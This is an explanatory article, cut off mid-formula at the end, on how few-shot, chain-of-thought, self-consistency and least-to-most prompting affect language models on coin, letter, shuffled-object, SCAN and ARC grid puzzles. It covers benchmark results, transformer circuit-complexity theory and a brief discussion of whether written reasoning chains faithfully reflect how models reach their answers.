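# Few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting for multi-step puzzles

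## How a prompt can help a model solve a puzzle

Few-shot prompting and chain-of-thought prompting are two ways to get better answers from a language model by changing the prompt rather than the model. In few-shot prompting, the user places a few solved examples before the question. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user has the model write out intermediate steps before answering. Puzzles are a convenient test of both methods because many take several steps to solve and have an answer that anyone can check.

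### Prompts and weights

A large language model is a program that takes a text and gives a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the result until the answer is complete. The model's input for each new token therefore includes whatever it has already written.

The probabilities for the next token depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, the numbers that developers adjust during training. If θ stands for the weights, the model computes P<sub>θ</sub>(next token | text so far). GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion weights, and a prompt does not change any of them. But the prompt is part of the text so far, so a different prompt can produce very different probabilities from the same weights.

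Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, measured how solved examples in a prompt affect GPT-3's performance on word puzzles. They gave it words with the letters shifted round in a cycle, such as "lyinevitab" for "inevitably". GPT-3 recovered 3.7% of the words with only an instruction and 37.9% with 100 solved examples in the prompt. On words with random punctuation between the letters, the score rose from 8.3% to 67.2%. The examples barely helped with words spelled backwards, where GPT-3 stayed below 1%.

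A solved example of this kind is called a demonstration (papers also say "exemplar" or "shot"). Few-shot prompting supplies a few demonstrations, or up to 100 in this early work, and zero-shot prompting supplies none. In-context learning is the general name for doing a task better because of what the prompt contains, with the model's weights unchanged. The word "learning" is somewhat loose, since Brown and colleagues left open whether a model picks up a new task from its demonstrations or recognizes one from its training. The improvement also doesn't carry over to the next call to the model unless the user puts the same material in the prompt again (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*).

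### Four ways to ask

*A coin starts heads up. Ana turns it over. Ben leaves it alone. Cleo turns it over. Is it heads up now?* The answer is yes, because the two turns cancel out. This puzzle is a variant of one in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). A user can give it to a model in four formats, which differ in whether the prompt includes demonstrations and whether it gets the model to write out steps.

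| Format | What comes before the puzzle | What comes after it | What the model should write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, direct | Nothing | "The answer is" | "yes" |
| Few-shot, direct | "A coin starts heads up. Dina turns it over. Eli leaves it alone. Is it heads up now? The answer is no." | Nothing | "The answer is yes." |
| Few-shot chain-of-thought | The same demonstration, but with steps ahead of its answer: "Only Dina turned the coin. One turn leaves it tails up. The answer is no." | Nothing | "Ana and Cleo turned the coin. Two turns bring it back to heads. The answer is yes." |
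| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | Nothing | "Let's think step by step." | Steps in the model's own format, then an answer |

A real few-shot prompt usually holds several demonstrations, often between four and eight. The two direct formats use direct answering, which means giving the answer without writing steps first. The steps in the other two formats are called a chain of thought. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the zero-shot version with its single all-purpose sentence. The procedure calls the model once to produce the steps, then again with those steps in the prompt and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" at the end.

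They also compared all four formats on text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, using a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems called MultiArith. Zero-shot direct answering got 17.7% right, and adding eight demonstrations without steps raised that to 33.8%. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" without any demonstrations resulted in 78.7%, and eight demonstrations with steps reached 93.0%. Most of the improvement on these problems came from writing steps rather than from seeing examples.

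Writing out steps may help because a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, as the text passes through a fixed number of layers. When the model has to answer at once, a hard problem therefore gets no more computation than an easy one. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) suggested in *Show Your Work* that this is part of why models fail at long calculations under those conditions. Steps give the model more passes before it commits to an answer, and somewhere to keep intermediate results. Once the text contains "after Ana, the coin is tails up", the model needs only that line and what Ben did to work out the coin's position after Ben.

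### Taking a vote among chains

The simplest way to generate text is to take the most probable token every time, which yields one chain of thought per prompt. The software can instead pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so that repeated runs give different chains. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, used this to build a method they called self-consistency. It samples several chains, ignores the steps and returns the most common final answer:

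$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a \in A} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

Here *A* is the set of possible answers, *m* is the number of chains, and *a<sub>i</sub>* is the final answer of chain *i*. The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the votes for answer *a*. If five chains on the coin puzzle end in yes, yes, no, yes and no, the method returns yes.

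Taking the most common answer from 40 chains per question raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B model from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The method is based on the idea that correct lines of reasoning end at the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each answer by the probability the model gave to the whole chain, adjusted for length. Accuracy was almost the same (74.1%) because the model gave its good and bad chains similar probabilities.

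Voting can work even when most chains are wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model that is right only 30% of the time, but whose wrong answers are spread over so many values that the right one still gets the most votes. This depends on the puzzle having many possible answers. The coin puzzle has only two, so all the wrong chains give the same answer. If each chain is right 40% of the time, independently of the others, a vote among five is right only about 32% of the time, and adding more chains lowers that further.

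### From demonstrations to reasoning models

Few-shot prompting became widely known with GPT-3 in 2020. The following year, Nye and colleagues introduced scratchpads, where a model writes intermediate results before its answer. For 29 + 57, the scratchpad records each digit of the sum and each carry. They mostly trained models to do this, but they also tried what was later called few-shot chain-of-thought prompting, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. A prompt with four worked examples of evaluating a polynomial raised a 137-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 8.8% to 20.1%.

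Wei and colleagues named chain-of-thought prompting in 2022. They wrote out the reasoning steps in the prompt's examples in ordinary sentences and showed that this improved sufficiently large models' results on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems. Self-consistency and zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting followed the same year.

In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that writes a long chain of thought without being prompted to. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company trained o1 by reinforcement learning, in which training makes a model's successful attempts more likely. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult exam for US high-school students, o1 averaged 74%, compared with 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. Such models are now called reasoning models.

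OpenAI published few details of the training, but DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives many more about a comparable model. In the first experiment, the Chinese company DeepSeek started with a model that had seen no worked solutions beyond those in its general training text. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and a program scored each attempt on its final answer and layout, but not on its steps. Training then favored the attempts that scored above the average for their group. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, while its responses grew much longer and came to include checking and changes of approach. The developers' template told the model to reason before answering, but they did not specify what the steps should contain.

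Reasoning models change what a prompting experiment measures. In 2022, a model given a bare question usually answered it directly, and a demonstration with steps led it to write out steps of its own. A reasoning model writes the steps without a demonstration, and demonstrations can even make its answers worse. DeepSeek found that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" the performance of its reasoning model, R1, and recommends describing the problem with no examples.

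### Puzzles with and without rules

How much a prompt can help also depends on the puzzle. *Puzzle Solving using Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Giadikiaroglou, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2024) divides puzzles into two classes. A rule-based puzzle has explicit rules for which moves are legal, what counts as winning or how each move changes the position. Sudoku and Minesweeper are examples, though Minesweeper also involves hidden information. Solving a rule-less puzzle depends on world knowledge and interpretation. The paper gives the riddle "What gets wetter the more it dries?" (a towel) as an example.

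Some puzzles don't fit neatly into either the rule-based or the rule-less class. The survey classes programming puzzles as rule-less, although a programming language has exact rules. The fact that turning a coin over swaps its faces isn't in the coin puzzle's text, but solving the puzzle requires no other outside knowledge. It otherwise resembles a rule-based puzzle.

The distinction matters most when checking a solution. A short program can verify a finished Sudoku grid and each entry along the way. Nobody can check the towel riddle this way, because the solver has to notice that "dries" can mean drying something else. A chain of thought that misses this can be sensible in every line and still end at the wrong object.

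### What would count as reasoning

When a prompt raises a model's score, people disagree about whether the model is reasoning, partly because they are asking different questions. At least four questions are involved, and each needs its own experiment.

If a model has learned a procedure, it should be able to apply it to puzzles with more steps than any demonstration or training example, which is called length generalization. Wang and colleagues tested this with demonstrations of two coin flips and questions with four. Nye and colleagues trained models on addition problems of up to eight digits and tested them on nine and ten. The models without a scratchpad failed completely, while those with one improved as they got larger. Scores can fall on long puzzles even when the procedure is sound, because each step is another chance to make a mistake. A model that gets each step right 99% of the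 time, with independent errors, will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

An experimenter can test a model by changing a puzzle's wording or details. Renaming Ana or swapping the coin for a playing card should leave the answer the same, but having Ben turn the coin over after all should change it. A model that fails this test may be relying on surface features of a familiar puzzle. The most likely cause is contamination, which means that the training data contains test questions or close copies of them. Brown and colleagues looked for 2,000 of their three-digit addition problems in GPT-3's training data and found only 17. Such a search finds exact copies but can miss a reworded puzzle.

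A person can test whether the steps in a chain are valid by checking each line. Wei and colleagues did this for 50 correct answers to math problems and found sound steps behind all but two. The check matters more on puzzles with few possible answers. On a yes-or-no coin puzzle, a model that guesses is right half the time, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the steps were valid.

A chain of thought can be valid and still have little to do with the answer, as when a student copies the result from the back of the book and then writes out the working. Faithfulness is the degree to which the written steps reflect what determined the answer. To test whether the answer depends on the steps, an experimenter can alter a step, cut the chain short or make the model answer before writing the chain, and see whether the answer changes. Faithfulness matters in practice because developers hope to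 monitor models by reading their chains. OpenAI proposed this for o1 on the assumption that the chain is "faithful and legible".

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a model that answers yes to every coin puzzle might write correct steps for the one about Ana, Ben and Cleo and reach the right answer, even though it would have said yes whatever the steps were. Another model might work out its answer entirely from its written steps and track the coin correctly through four people, but make a mistake when there are forty.

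## Coin flips, last letters and shuffled objects

A person solving the coin puzzle keeps track of whether the coin is heads up or tails up after each name. Joining the last letters of several words requires keeping track of the letters so far, and following objects as people swap them requires keeping track of who has each one. None of these puzzles requires outside knowledge, and an experimenter can lengthen any of them by adding a name, a word or a swap. They therefore show the effect of writing out steps more simply than most puzzles do.

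### From two words to four

Wei and colleagues devised the coin and letter tasks for their 2022 experiments. In the letter task, a model takes the last letter of each word in a name and joins them, so "Amy Brown" gives "yn". They chose last letters because models could already join first letters without writing out the steps. GPT-3 did this correctly for nine of the ten names they tried, perhaps because initials, unlike strings of last letters, are common in ordinary text.

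Their demonstrations spelled out the whole method. One on "Lady Gaga" gives the last letter of each word and then joins the two to make "ya". In a coin demonstration, Maybelle flips the coin and Shalonda doesn't. The steps count one flip, note that one is odd, and conclude that the coin is tails up. This method counts flips instead of following the coin from person to person, which works because the order of the flips makes no difference. If *f<sub>i</sub>* is 1 when person *i* flips the coin and 0 otherwise, a coin that starts heads up ends that way exactly when

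$$f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_n \text{ is even.}$$

Computer scientists call the coin-flip task the parity problem. Wei and colleagues also wrote prompts without the reasoning steps for comparison, and *Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2024) reprints some of them.

Every demonstration involved two words or two people, while the test puzzles had two, three or four. The table shows Wei and colleagues' results on last letters for three sizes of Google's PaLM.

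| Model (number of weights) | Two words, direct | Two words, with steps | Three words, with steps | Four words, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B (8 billion) | 2.6% | under 20% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| PaLM 62B (62 billion) | 6.8% | 85% | 59.6% | 13.4% |
| PaLM 540B (540 billion) | 7.6% | 99% | 94.8% | 63.0% |

Direct answering failed on the longer names at every model size. With chain-of-thought prompting, the largest model, PaLM 540B, nearly always succeeded on names as long as those in its demonstrations and often succeeded on longer ones. If the risk of error were the same for each word, a model that gets 99% of two-word names right should get about 98% of four-word names right. PaLM 540B got 63.0%, so the longer names were harder for it in some way beyond having more words to get wrong.

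On the coin puzzle, PaLM 540B got every two-person instance right when it wrote out its steps, but it also got nearly all of them right when it answered directly. Two people can flip or not flip in only four combinations, so a model could do well by matching each puzzle to a demonstration with the same combination. Direct answering no longer worked with three or four people. Writing out the steps raised PaLM 62B's score from 43.9% to 91.0% with three people, and from 38.3% to 72.4% with four.

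The smallest models gained little or nothing from the steps. The 8-billion-weight version of LaMDA, an earlier family of Google models, scored 55.5% on two-person coin puzzles, where guessing would get about 50%. The 137-billion-weight version scored 99.6%. Wei and colleagues point out that the demonstrations already supplied a perfect solution method, which the model only had to repeat with new names. Small models still failed to do this, and on math problems they wrote fluent chains that made no logical sense. Wei and colleagues put the threshold for benefiting from the steps at around 100 billion weights, although PaLM 62B already did well on two-word names.

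The wording of the steps mattered too, particularly for the coin puzzles. Three of the researchers separately wrote steps for the same demonstrations. On two-person puzzles, LaMDA 137B scored 99.6% with one researcher's steps, 77.5% with another's and 71.4% with the third's, all well above the 49.0% it scored when answering directly. Shuffling the order of the demonstrations also changed the coin scores a lot, with a standard deviation of 11 points for the third set. Wei and colleagues suggest that several demonstrations in a row with the same answer push a model toward that answer.

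### What the steps have to contain

A demonstration with steps differs from one without in several ways at once. It is longer, it shows how to set up the problem, and it leads the model to write more before it answers. To separate these effects, Wei and colleagues altered the demonstrations in three ways. These are the scores for LaMDA 137B on the GSM8K math problems and on two-step letter and coin puzzles:

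| What the demonstrations contain | GSM8K | Last letters | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% | 5.8% | 49.0% |
| Steps, then answer | 14.3% | 77.5% | 99.6% |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4% | not tested | not tested |
| Row of dots, then answer | 6.4% | 7.2% | 50.7% |
| Answer, then steps | 6.1% | 0.0% | 50.2% |

In the equation version, the model wrote only an equation before its answer. If steps helped just by getting the model to state the calculation, this should have worked as well as full steps. On MAWPS, a collection of easier word problems, it raised accuracy from 43.2% to 50.1%, compared with 57.9% for full steps. It didn't help on GSM8K. Wei and colleagues concluded that GSM8K problems are too complicated for a model to turn straight into an equation, and that the sentences in the full steps also help.

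The researchers used dots to test whether a model benefits from extra computation regardless of what it writes. Each dot gives the model another pass through its layers before the answer, as a word would. For the math problems, they used as many dots as the needed equation had characters. The scores stayed close to those for direct answering, so extra passes alone weren't enough. This result applies to a model that had never learned to calculate with dots, and researchers later trained models that could.

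Putting the steps after the answer tested whether they help by prompting the model to recall relevant knowledge. The prompt still contained all the worked explanations, but the model had to answer before writing any of its own. Accuracy on the coin flips fell to chance, and the model got none of the letter puzzles right. On these two tasks, the worked explanations helped only if the model could write its own steps first and use them to answer.

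### Shuffled objects and no demonstrations

The demonstrations in these experiments showed the method, so the results don't establish whether a model could find it by itself. Kojima and colleagues tested this on text-davinci-002 by adding "Let's think step by step" to puzzles given without demonstrations. On four-word names, accuracy rose from 0.2% to 57.6%, not far below the 63.0% that PaLM 540B reached after seeing demonstrations with two words. The models differ, so the comparison is loose, but text-davinci-002 evidently had some workable method without being shown one.

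On coin puzzles with four people, zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy from 12.8% to 91.4%. The starting figure is misleading because random guessing would get about half of these puzzles right. With a plain "The answer is" as the phrase that asks for the final answer, direct answering got 53.8% and zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting got 87.8%. The gain from reasoning in steps is therefore closer to 34 points than to 79.

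They also tried a puzzle about shuffled objects from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. In a small puzzle of this kind, Alice holds a red ball, Bob a blue one and Claire a green one. Alice and Bob swap, then Bob and Claire, then Alice and Claire.

| After | Alice | Bob | Claire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | red | blue | green |
| Alice and Bob swap | blue | red | green |
| Bob and Claire swap | blue | green | red |
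| Alice and Claire swap | red | green | blue |

A solver can write each row using only the row above it and the next swap. Without the rows, the solver has to combine all three swaps at once. A solver who ignored the swaps would still be right about Alice, who ends with the ball she started with, but wrong about Bob and Claire.

Unlike coin flips, swaps can't be reduced to a count, because their order matters. If Bob and Claire swap before Alice and Bob do, and the last swap stays the same, Alice ends up with the blue ball. Text-davinci-002 did worse on this puzzle than on the coin flips. With three objects, it scored 31.3% when it answered directly, about the same as guessing among three options, and 52.4% when it wrote out the steps first.

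### Breaking a long puzzle into short ones

With chain-of-thought prompting, a model does poorly on puzzles much longer than its demonstrations. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, addressed this by having the model split a puzzle into smaller ones and solve them in order, with each answer added to the prompt for the next. Both the splitting and the solving use few-shot prompting. They took the name least-to-most prompting from educational psychology, where it means teaching a skill through a graded series of prompts.

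Suppose the puzzle is to join the last letters of "amber, frost, lemon, quill". In the first stage, the prompt contains an example of a three-word list broken into ever longer pieces. The model does the same for the new list and writes "amber", then "amber, frost", then "amber, frost, lemon", then the full list.

The second-stage prompt has two demonstrations. The first is a base case, which joins the last letters of "think, machine" from scratch to give "ke". The second is a recursive step, which extends the list to "think, machine, learning", starts from the known result "ke", and adds "g" to get "keg". The software then gives the model the pieces of the new list one at a time. After the model answers "rt" for "amber, frost", the software adds that result to the prompt and asks about "amber, frost, lemon". The model adds "n" to get "rtn", and in the final call it adds "l" to get "rtnl".

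A chain-of-thought prompt for the same task uses the same two lists, but its steps for "think, machine, learning" start again from the first word. Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, using 500 lists of random words for each length.

| Length of list | Few-shot, direct | Few-shot chain-of-thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|---|
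| 4 words | 0.0% | 84.2% | 94.0% |
| 6 words | 0.0% | 69.2% | 88.4% |
| 8 words | 0.0% | 50.2% | 83.0% |
| 10 words | 0.0% | 39.8% | 76.4% |
| 12 words | 0.0% | 31.8% | 74.0% |

If every word carried the same independent risk of error, chain-of-thought prompting's 84.2% accuracy on four words would mean about 60% on twelve. Its actual score was roughly half that. For least-to-most prompting, the same calculation gives 83%, and the actual score was 74.0%. Chain-of-thought prompting probably fell further short because it ends by joining all the letters at once, a step that grows with the list and that the demonstrations never showed at that size. In least-to-most prompting, the model adds one letter at a time however long the list is.

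The least-to-most prompt is also longer, since it includes a demonstration of how to split the list. Zhou and colleagues checked whether that explained its advantage by giving the chain-of-thought prompt more demonstrations. With eight demonstrations, chain-of-thought prompting reached 38.4% on twelve-word lists, far below the 74.0% for least-to-most prompting. Most of the mistakes in least-to-most prompting were in joining letters rather than finding them. For example, the model had "dte" and needed to add "w", but answered "dte" again.

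The difference was even larger on SCAN, a set of commands in simplified English that a solver has to turn into sequences of actions, so that "look thrice after jump" becomes JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK. In its hardest version, the test commands require longer sequences than any in the training examples, and ordinary neural networks trained on the task do badly. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) illustrates the method with the command "look around right thrice and walk twice". The model splits it into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice", then translates these in order. Looking right means turning right and looking, looking around right repeats that pair four times, and "thrice" repeats all of that three times. The complete answer has 26 actions.

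With eight demonstrations of splitting and fourteen of translating, code-davinci-002 got 99.7% of the long commands right. Chain-of-thought prompting with the same fourteen translations scored 16.2%, and direct answering scored 16.7%. Written steps alone did not improve accuracy on SCAN, and nearly all of the improvement came from splitting the command. Earlier systems designed for SCAN trained on more than 15,000 examples.

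This result also depended a good deal on the people who wrote the prompts. They knew the rules of SCAN, chose demonstrations intended to cover the meaning of every command, and let the model write shorthand such as `"LOOK" * 2`, which a script later expanded. SCAN's commands come from a grammar of only 20 rules, so a few examples can show how to split any command. If the hard part of a puzzle is finding the right subproblems, a user would have to largely solve it before writing such a prompt.

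### BIG-Bench Hard and its successor

Researchers soon tested whether writing out steps would help as much on a wider range of puzzles. In *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them* (2022), Suzgun and colleagues selected 23 of BIG-Bench's more than 200 tasks for a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), they dropped tasks that were too small, had too many parts, lacked scores from human raters or were difficult to grade automatically. They also dropped every task on which the best reported model had already beaten the average human rater. The remaining tasks include tracking shuffled objects, working out dates, and evaluating expressions built from "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not".

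Suzgun and colleagues gave models a few demonstrations per task, with or without reasoning steps. With steps, PaLM beat the average human rater on 10 of the 23 tasks, and code-davinci-002 did so on 17. The average accuracy of code-davinci-002 was 56.6% when it answered directly and 73.9% with steps. This gain is probably larger than it would be across all of BIG-Bench, because they picked tasks on which earlier models, mostly answering directly, had done badly.

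BIG-Bench Hard no longer separates the best models. By early 2025 they had near-perfect scores on many of its tasks, and researchers built a replacement, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, with a harder task for each of the original 23. The new benchmark's official score is the harmonic mean of the task accuracies, which is lower than the ordinary average when performance is uneven. A model with 90% on one task and 10% on another has an ordinary average of 50% but a harmonic mean of 18%. The best model the benchmark's developers tested at release was OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a harmonic mean of 44.8% and an ordinary average over all questions of 54.2%.

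Scores have risen a lot since then. Google DeepMind's documentation, *Gemma 4 31B*, lists a score of 74.4% for that model, which has 31 billion weights and can be downloaded by anyone. The company doesn't state which average it used, but the 19.3% it lists for its earlier Gemma 3 27B is close to that model's ordinary average in the original results, so 74.4% is best compared with 54.2%. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models independently, had reviewed Gemma 4 by April 6, 2026, and larger models released since then probably score higher. Gemma 4 writes a chain of thought when its thinking mode is on, while Gemma 3's score is for answers without one. The two models also differ in their training, so the 55-point difference between them doesn't measure what the written steps add.

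Given this result, the 2022 threshold of 100 billion weights seems to have depended on how developers trained models at the time. Gemma 4 31B has half as many weights as PaLM 62B, which scored only 13.4% on four-word names. Size still matters within a family, since the smallest Gemma 4 model gets 21.9% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. *ReSyn* (2026) tested models with around 7 billion weights and found that one did worse than always giving each task's most common answer. Extra training on automatically generated puzzles raised its accuracy by about 27% in relative terms, but only to 14.29%.

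Researchers were still using the benchmark in September 2026. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) describes it as so difficult that even the strongest reasoning models get only modest scores. That description was reasonable in early 2025, but it doesn't fit Gemma 4's result.

### What written steps let a transformer compute

Experiments show how particular models behave, but theorists have asked more generally which puzzles a transformer could ever solve without writing steps. All the models in this section are transformers, networks that process the tokens of a text in parallel within each layer. A longer puzzle gives each layer more tokens to process at once, but the number of layers stays fixed.

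Theorists describe this limit by comparing transformers with circuits made of simple logic gates. The class TC<sup>0</sup> contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. The number of gates can grow with the input, but no faster than some fixed power of its length. Each gate can check whether at least a certain number of its inputs are on. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer that answers without writing out intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC<sup>0</sup>, assuming that the precision of the numbers inside the model grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length.

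A second class, NC<sup>1</sup>, allows the number of layers to grow with the logarithm of the input's length, but each gate takes only two inputs. It contains everything in TC<sup>0</sup>, and most theorists believe it contains more. Shuffled objects are central to this question. If σ<sub>t</sub> stands for the rearrangement at step *t*, the final arrangement after *n* steps is

$$s_n = (\sigma_n \circ \sigma_{n-1} \circ \dots \circ \sigma_1)(s_0)$$

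where *s*<sub>0</sub> is the starting arrangement and the small circle means "applied after". In 1986, David Barrington proved that with five objects this problem is complete for NC<sup>1</sup>, which means that anyone could rewrite every other problem in the class as a question about a long list of rearrangements. Restricting the puzzle to swaps doesn't make it easier, because at most four swaps produce any rearrangement of five objects. So if a fixed-depth transformer could follow five objects through lists of any length without writing steps, TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> would be the same class.

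With three or four objects, the problem is in TC<sup>0</sup>, because circuits can take shortcuts that don't exist for five. The theory therefore doesn't rule out solving the puzzle about Alice, Bob and Claire, though it does rule out solving the five-person version if TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> differ.

Writing steps removes the limit because the model reads each line it has written before producing the next. A list of 100 swaps becomes 100 small updates, and each one fits easily within a fixed number of layers. Three sets of results make this precise:

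- Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations. If TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> differ, a transformer of fixed depth that answers directly would have to grow faster than any power of the problem's length. A transformer of constant size can solve both kinds of problem by writing out the derivation.
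- Merrill and Sabharwal, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), showed that the number of steps matters. A number that grows with the logarithm of the input's length adds only a little. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of operations limited in the same way.
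- Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, matched steps to gates: with *T* steps, a transformer can solve any problem that a circuit with *T* gates can. They also trained small transformers to combine rearrangements, and writing steps greatly improved their accuracy.

As of August 2026, nobody had proved that TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> differ. In 2019, Chen and Tell showed that a fairly small strengthening of a known lower bound on circuit size for an NC<sup>1</sup>-complete problem would prove that they do, but no one has achieved it. The claim that a transformer can't follow five shuffled objects without writing out steps therefore still rests on a conjecture.

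The theory doesn't explain why models failed at coin flips. Parity is in TC<sup>0</sup>, since a circuit with the same few layers can count the flips and check whether the total is odd for any number of people. The theorems also describe what happens as puzzles get longer without limit. For two-person puzzles, a transformer needs to store only four answers, yet LaMDA 137B scored no better than chance on these puzzles when it answered directly.

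This failure concerns what the model had learned, while the theorems are about what a transformer can express. A transformer can express a solution if some setting of its weights would produce it, but training may never find that setting. The proofs about written steps likewise show only that suitable weights exist. PaLM 8B couldn't carry out the letter procedure even with it in the prompt, and later tests found that much stronger models also became less accurate on far longer lists of flips and words.

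Even when a model is capable of a task, its success can depend on how the steps in the prompt are written. In preliminary experiments, Wei and colleagues used chain-of-thought prompting to try to get models to reverse a list of five items. Two of the researchers couldn't write demonstrations that worked, despite their best efforts, but a third wrote a set that solved the task perfectly.

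## Grid puzzles in which the rule must be inferred from examples

In each puzzle from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the demonstrations are pairs of colored grids, and a single unstated rule turns each input grid into its output. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new input. These puzzles can't be posed zero-shot, because the new grid alone doesn't show what to do with it. A coin puzzle, by contrast, makes sense without demonstrations, which only show a model how to work through it.

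François Chollet introduced ARC in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) to measure how efficiently a system picks up new skills rather than how much it already knows. Most puzzles have about three demonstrations, on grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colors. The rules involve ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry. The ARC Prize Foundation now runs yearly contests with these puzzles and tests new models on them. It calls the original set ARC-AGI-1 and released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025.

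### A small example

A language model usually reads the grids as text, with a digit for each color. In this made-up puzzle, 0 is the black background:

```
Demonstration 1       Demonstration 2       Test
5 0 0     0 0 5       0 0 2     2 0 0       7 0 0     ? ? ?
5 0 0  →  0 0 5       0 4 0  →  0 4 0       0 0 6  →  ? ? ?
0 0 0     0 0 0       0 0 0     0 0 0       0 8 8     ? ? ?
```

The first demonstration fits at least two rules, sliding every colored cell to the right edge or mirroring the grid from left to right. In the second, the 2 moves left and the 4 stays where it is, so the rule can't be sliding. Mirroring the test grid gives the rows 0 0 7, 6 0 0, and 8 8 0.

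Swapping the outer columns also fits both demonstrations, because with three columns it is the same as mirroring. On a test grid with four columns, the two rules would give different answers. A few examples never fully determine a rule, so a solver also needs a preference among the rules that fit, usually for the simplest.

Under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, a solver has two attempts at each test grid and must get every cell right. The chance of a mistake grows with the number of cells, as it does with the number of reasoning steps, so a solver with independent 99% accuracy on each cell would get a 20-by-20 grid fully correct only about 2% of the time.

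### How a model might learn from demonstrations

Researchers have proposed several accounts of how in-context learning works, and they differ in what they predict for a rule the model has never met. According to Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, the model works out which of the patterns from its training the prompt belongs to. If *c* stands for a hidden pattern, or concept, and *y* for the output, then

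$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(y \mid c, \text{prompt})\; p(c \mid \text{prompt})\, dc$$

The last factor is the probability of each concept given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to how common the concept was in training, multiplied by how well it predicts the demonstrations. In the example above, mirroring and sliding predict the first demonstration equally well. Sliding gives almost no probability to the second, so mirroring ends up with nearly all the probability. A concept that starts with zero probability stays at zero however many demonstrations the prompt contains.

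To test this, Xie and colleagues trained small networks on artificial text generated from a mixture of hidden patterns. More demonstrations improved the networks' predictions when the prompt followed one of those patterns, but not when it followed a new one. Under this account, a model could still infer some new ARC rules, because it might have learned to expect combinations of familiar operations, such as mirroring a grid and then recoloring it.

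Puzzles from high-school linguistics contests are a less artificial example. The solver must infer an unfamiliar language's grammar from a few translated phrases. Majmudar and Filatova (2025), in *Can LLMs Solve and Generate Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?*, found that OpenAI's o1 beat the average human contestant on most types of puzzle. But its 19 perfect scores were mostly on well-documented languages such as Italian, Japanese and Turkish. On a puzzle about Afrihili, a constructed language with few written texts, people averaged 89% and o1 got 48%. Majmudar and Filatova suspect that o1 often translated from what it knew of a language without solving the puzzle.

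*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) investigates which parts of a transformer are responsible for in-context learning. An attention head is a component that lets a model use earlier tokens to predict the next one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. For example, if B followed A earlier in the text, the head predicts B after the next A.

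The researchers measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This gap widened abruptly early in training, when induction heads formed. Removing these heads from small models greatly reduced the gap. For large models the evidence was mostly correlational, though some of their heads also matched looser patterns, such as the same phrase in another language.

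Exact copying is of little use on the test grid above. Its second row, 0 0 6, resembles the earlier 0 0 2, so a head that matched loosely could help produce 6 0 0. The third row, 0 8 8, doesn't closely resemble any row in the demonstrations. On this account, a model can follow a new rule if the test case looks enough like an earlier one, but needs some further mechanism if it doesn't.

A third proposal compares reading demonstrations to training. Gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, adjusts its weights repeatedly in whichever direction reduces the error. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023) that a simplified attention layer can produce the same prediction as one such adjustment to a small linear model, without changing the transformer's own weights. For *N* demonstrations with inputs *x<sub>i</sub>* and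 outputs *y<sub>i</sub>*, a linear model that starts with all its weights at zero predicts, after one step of size η,

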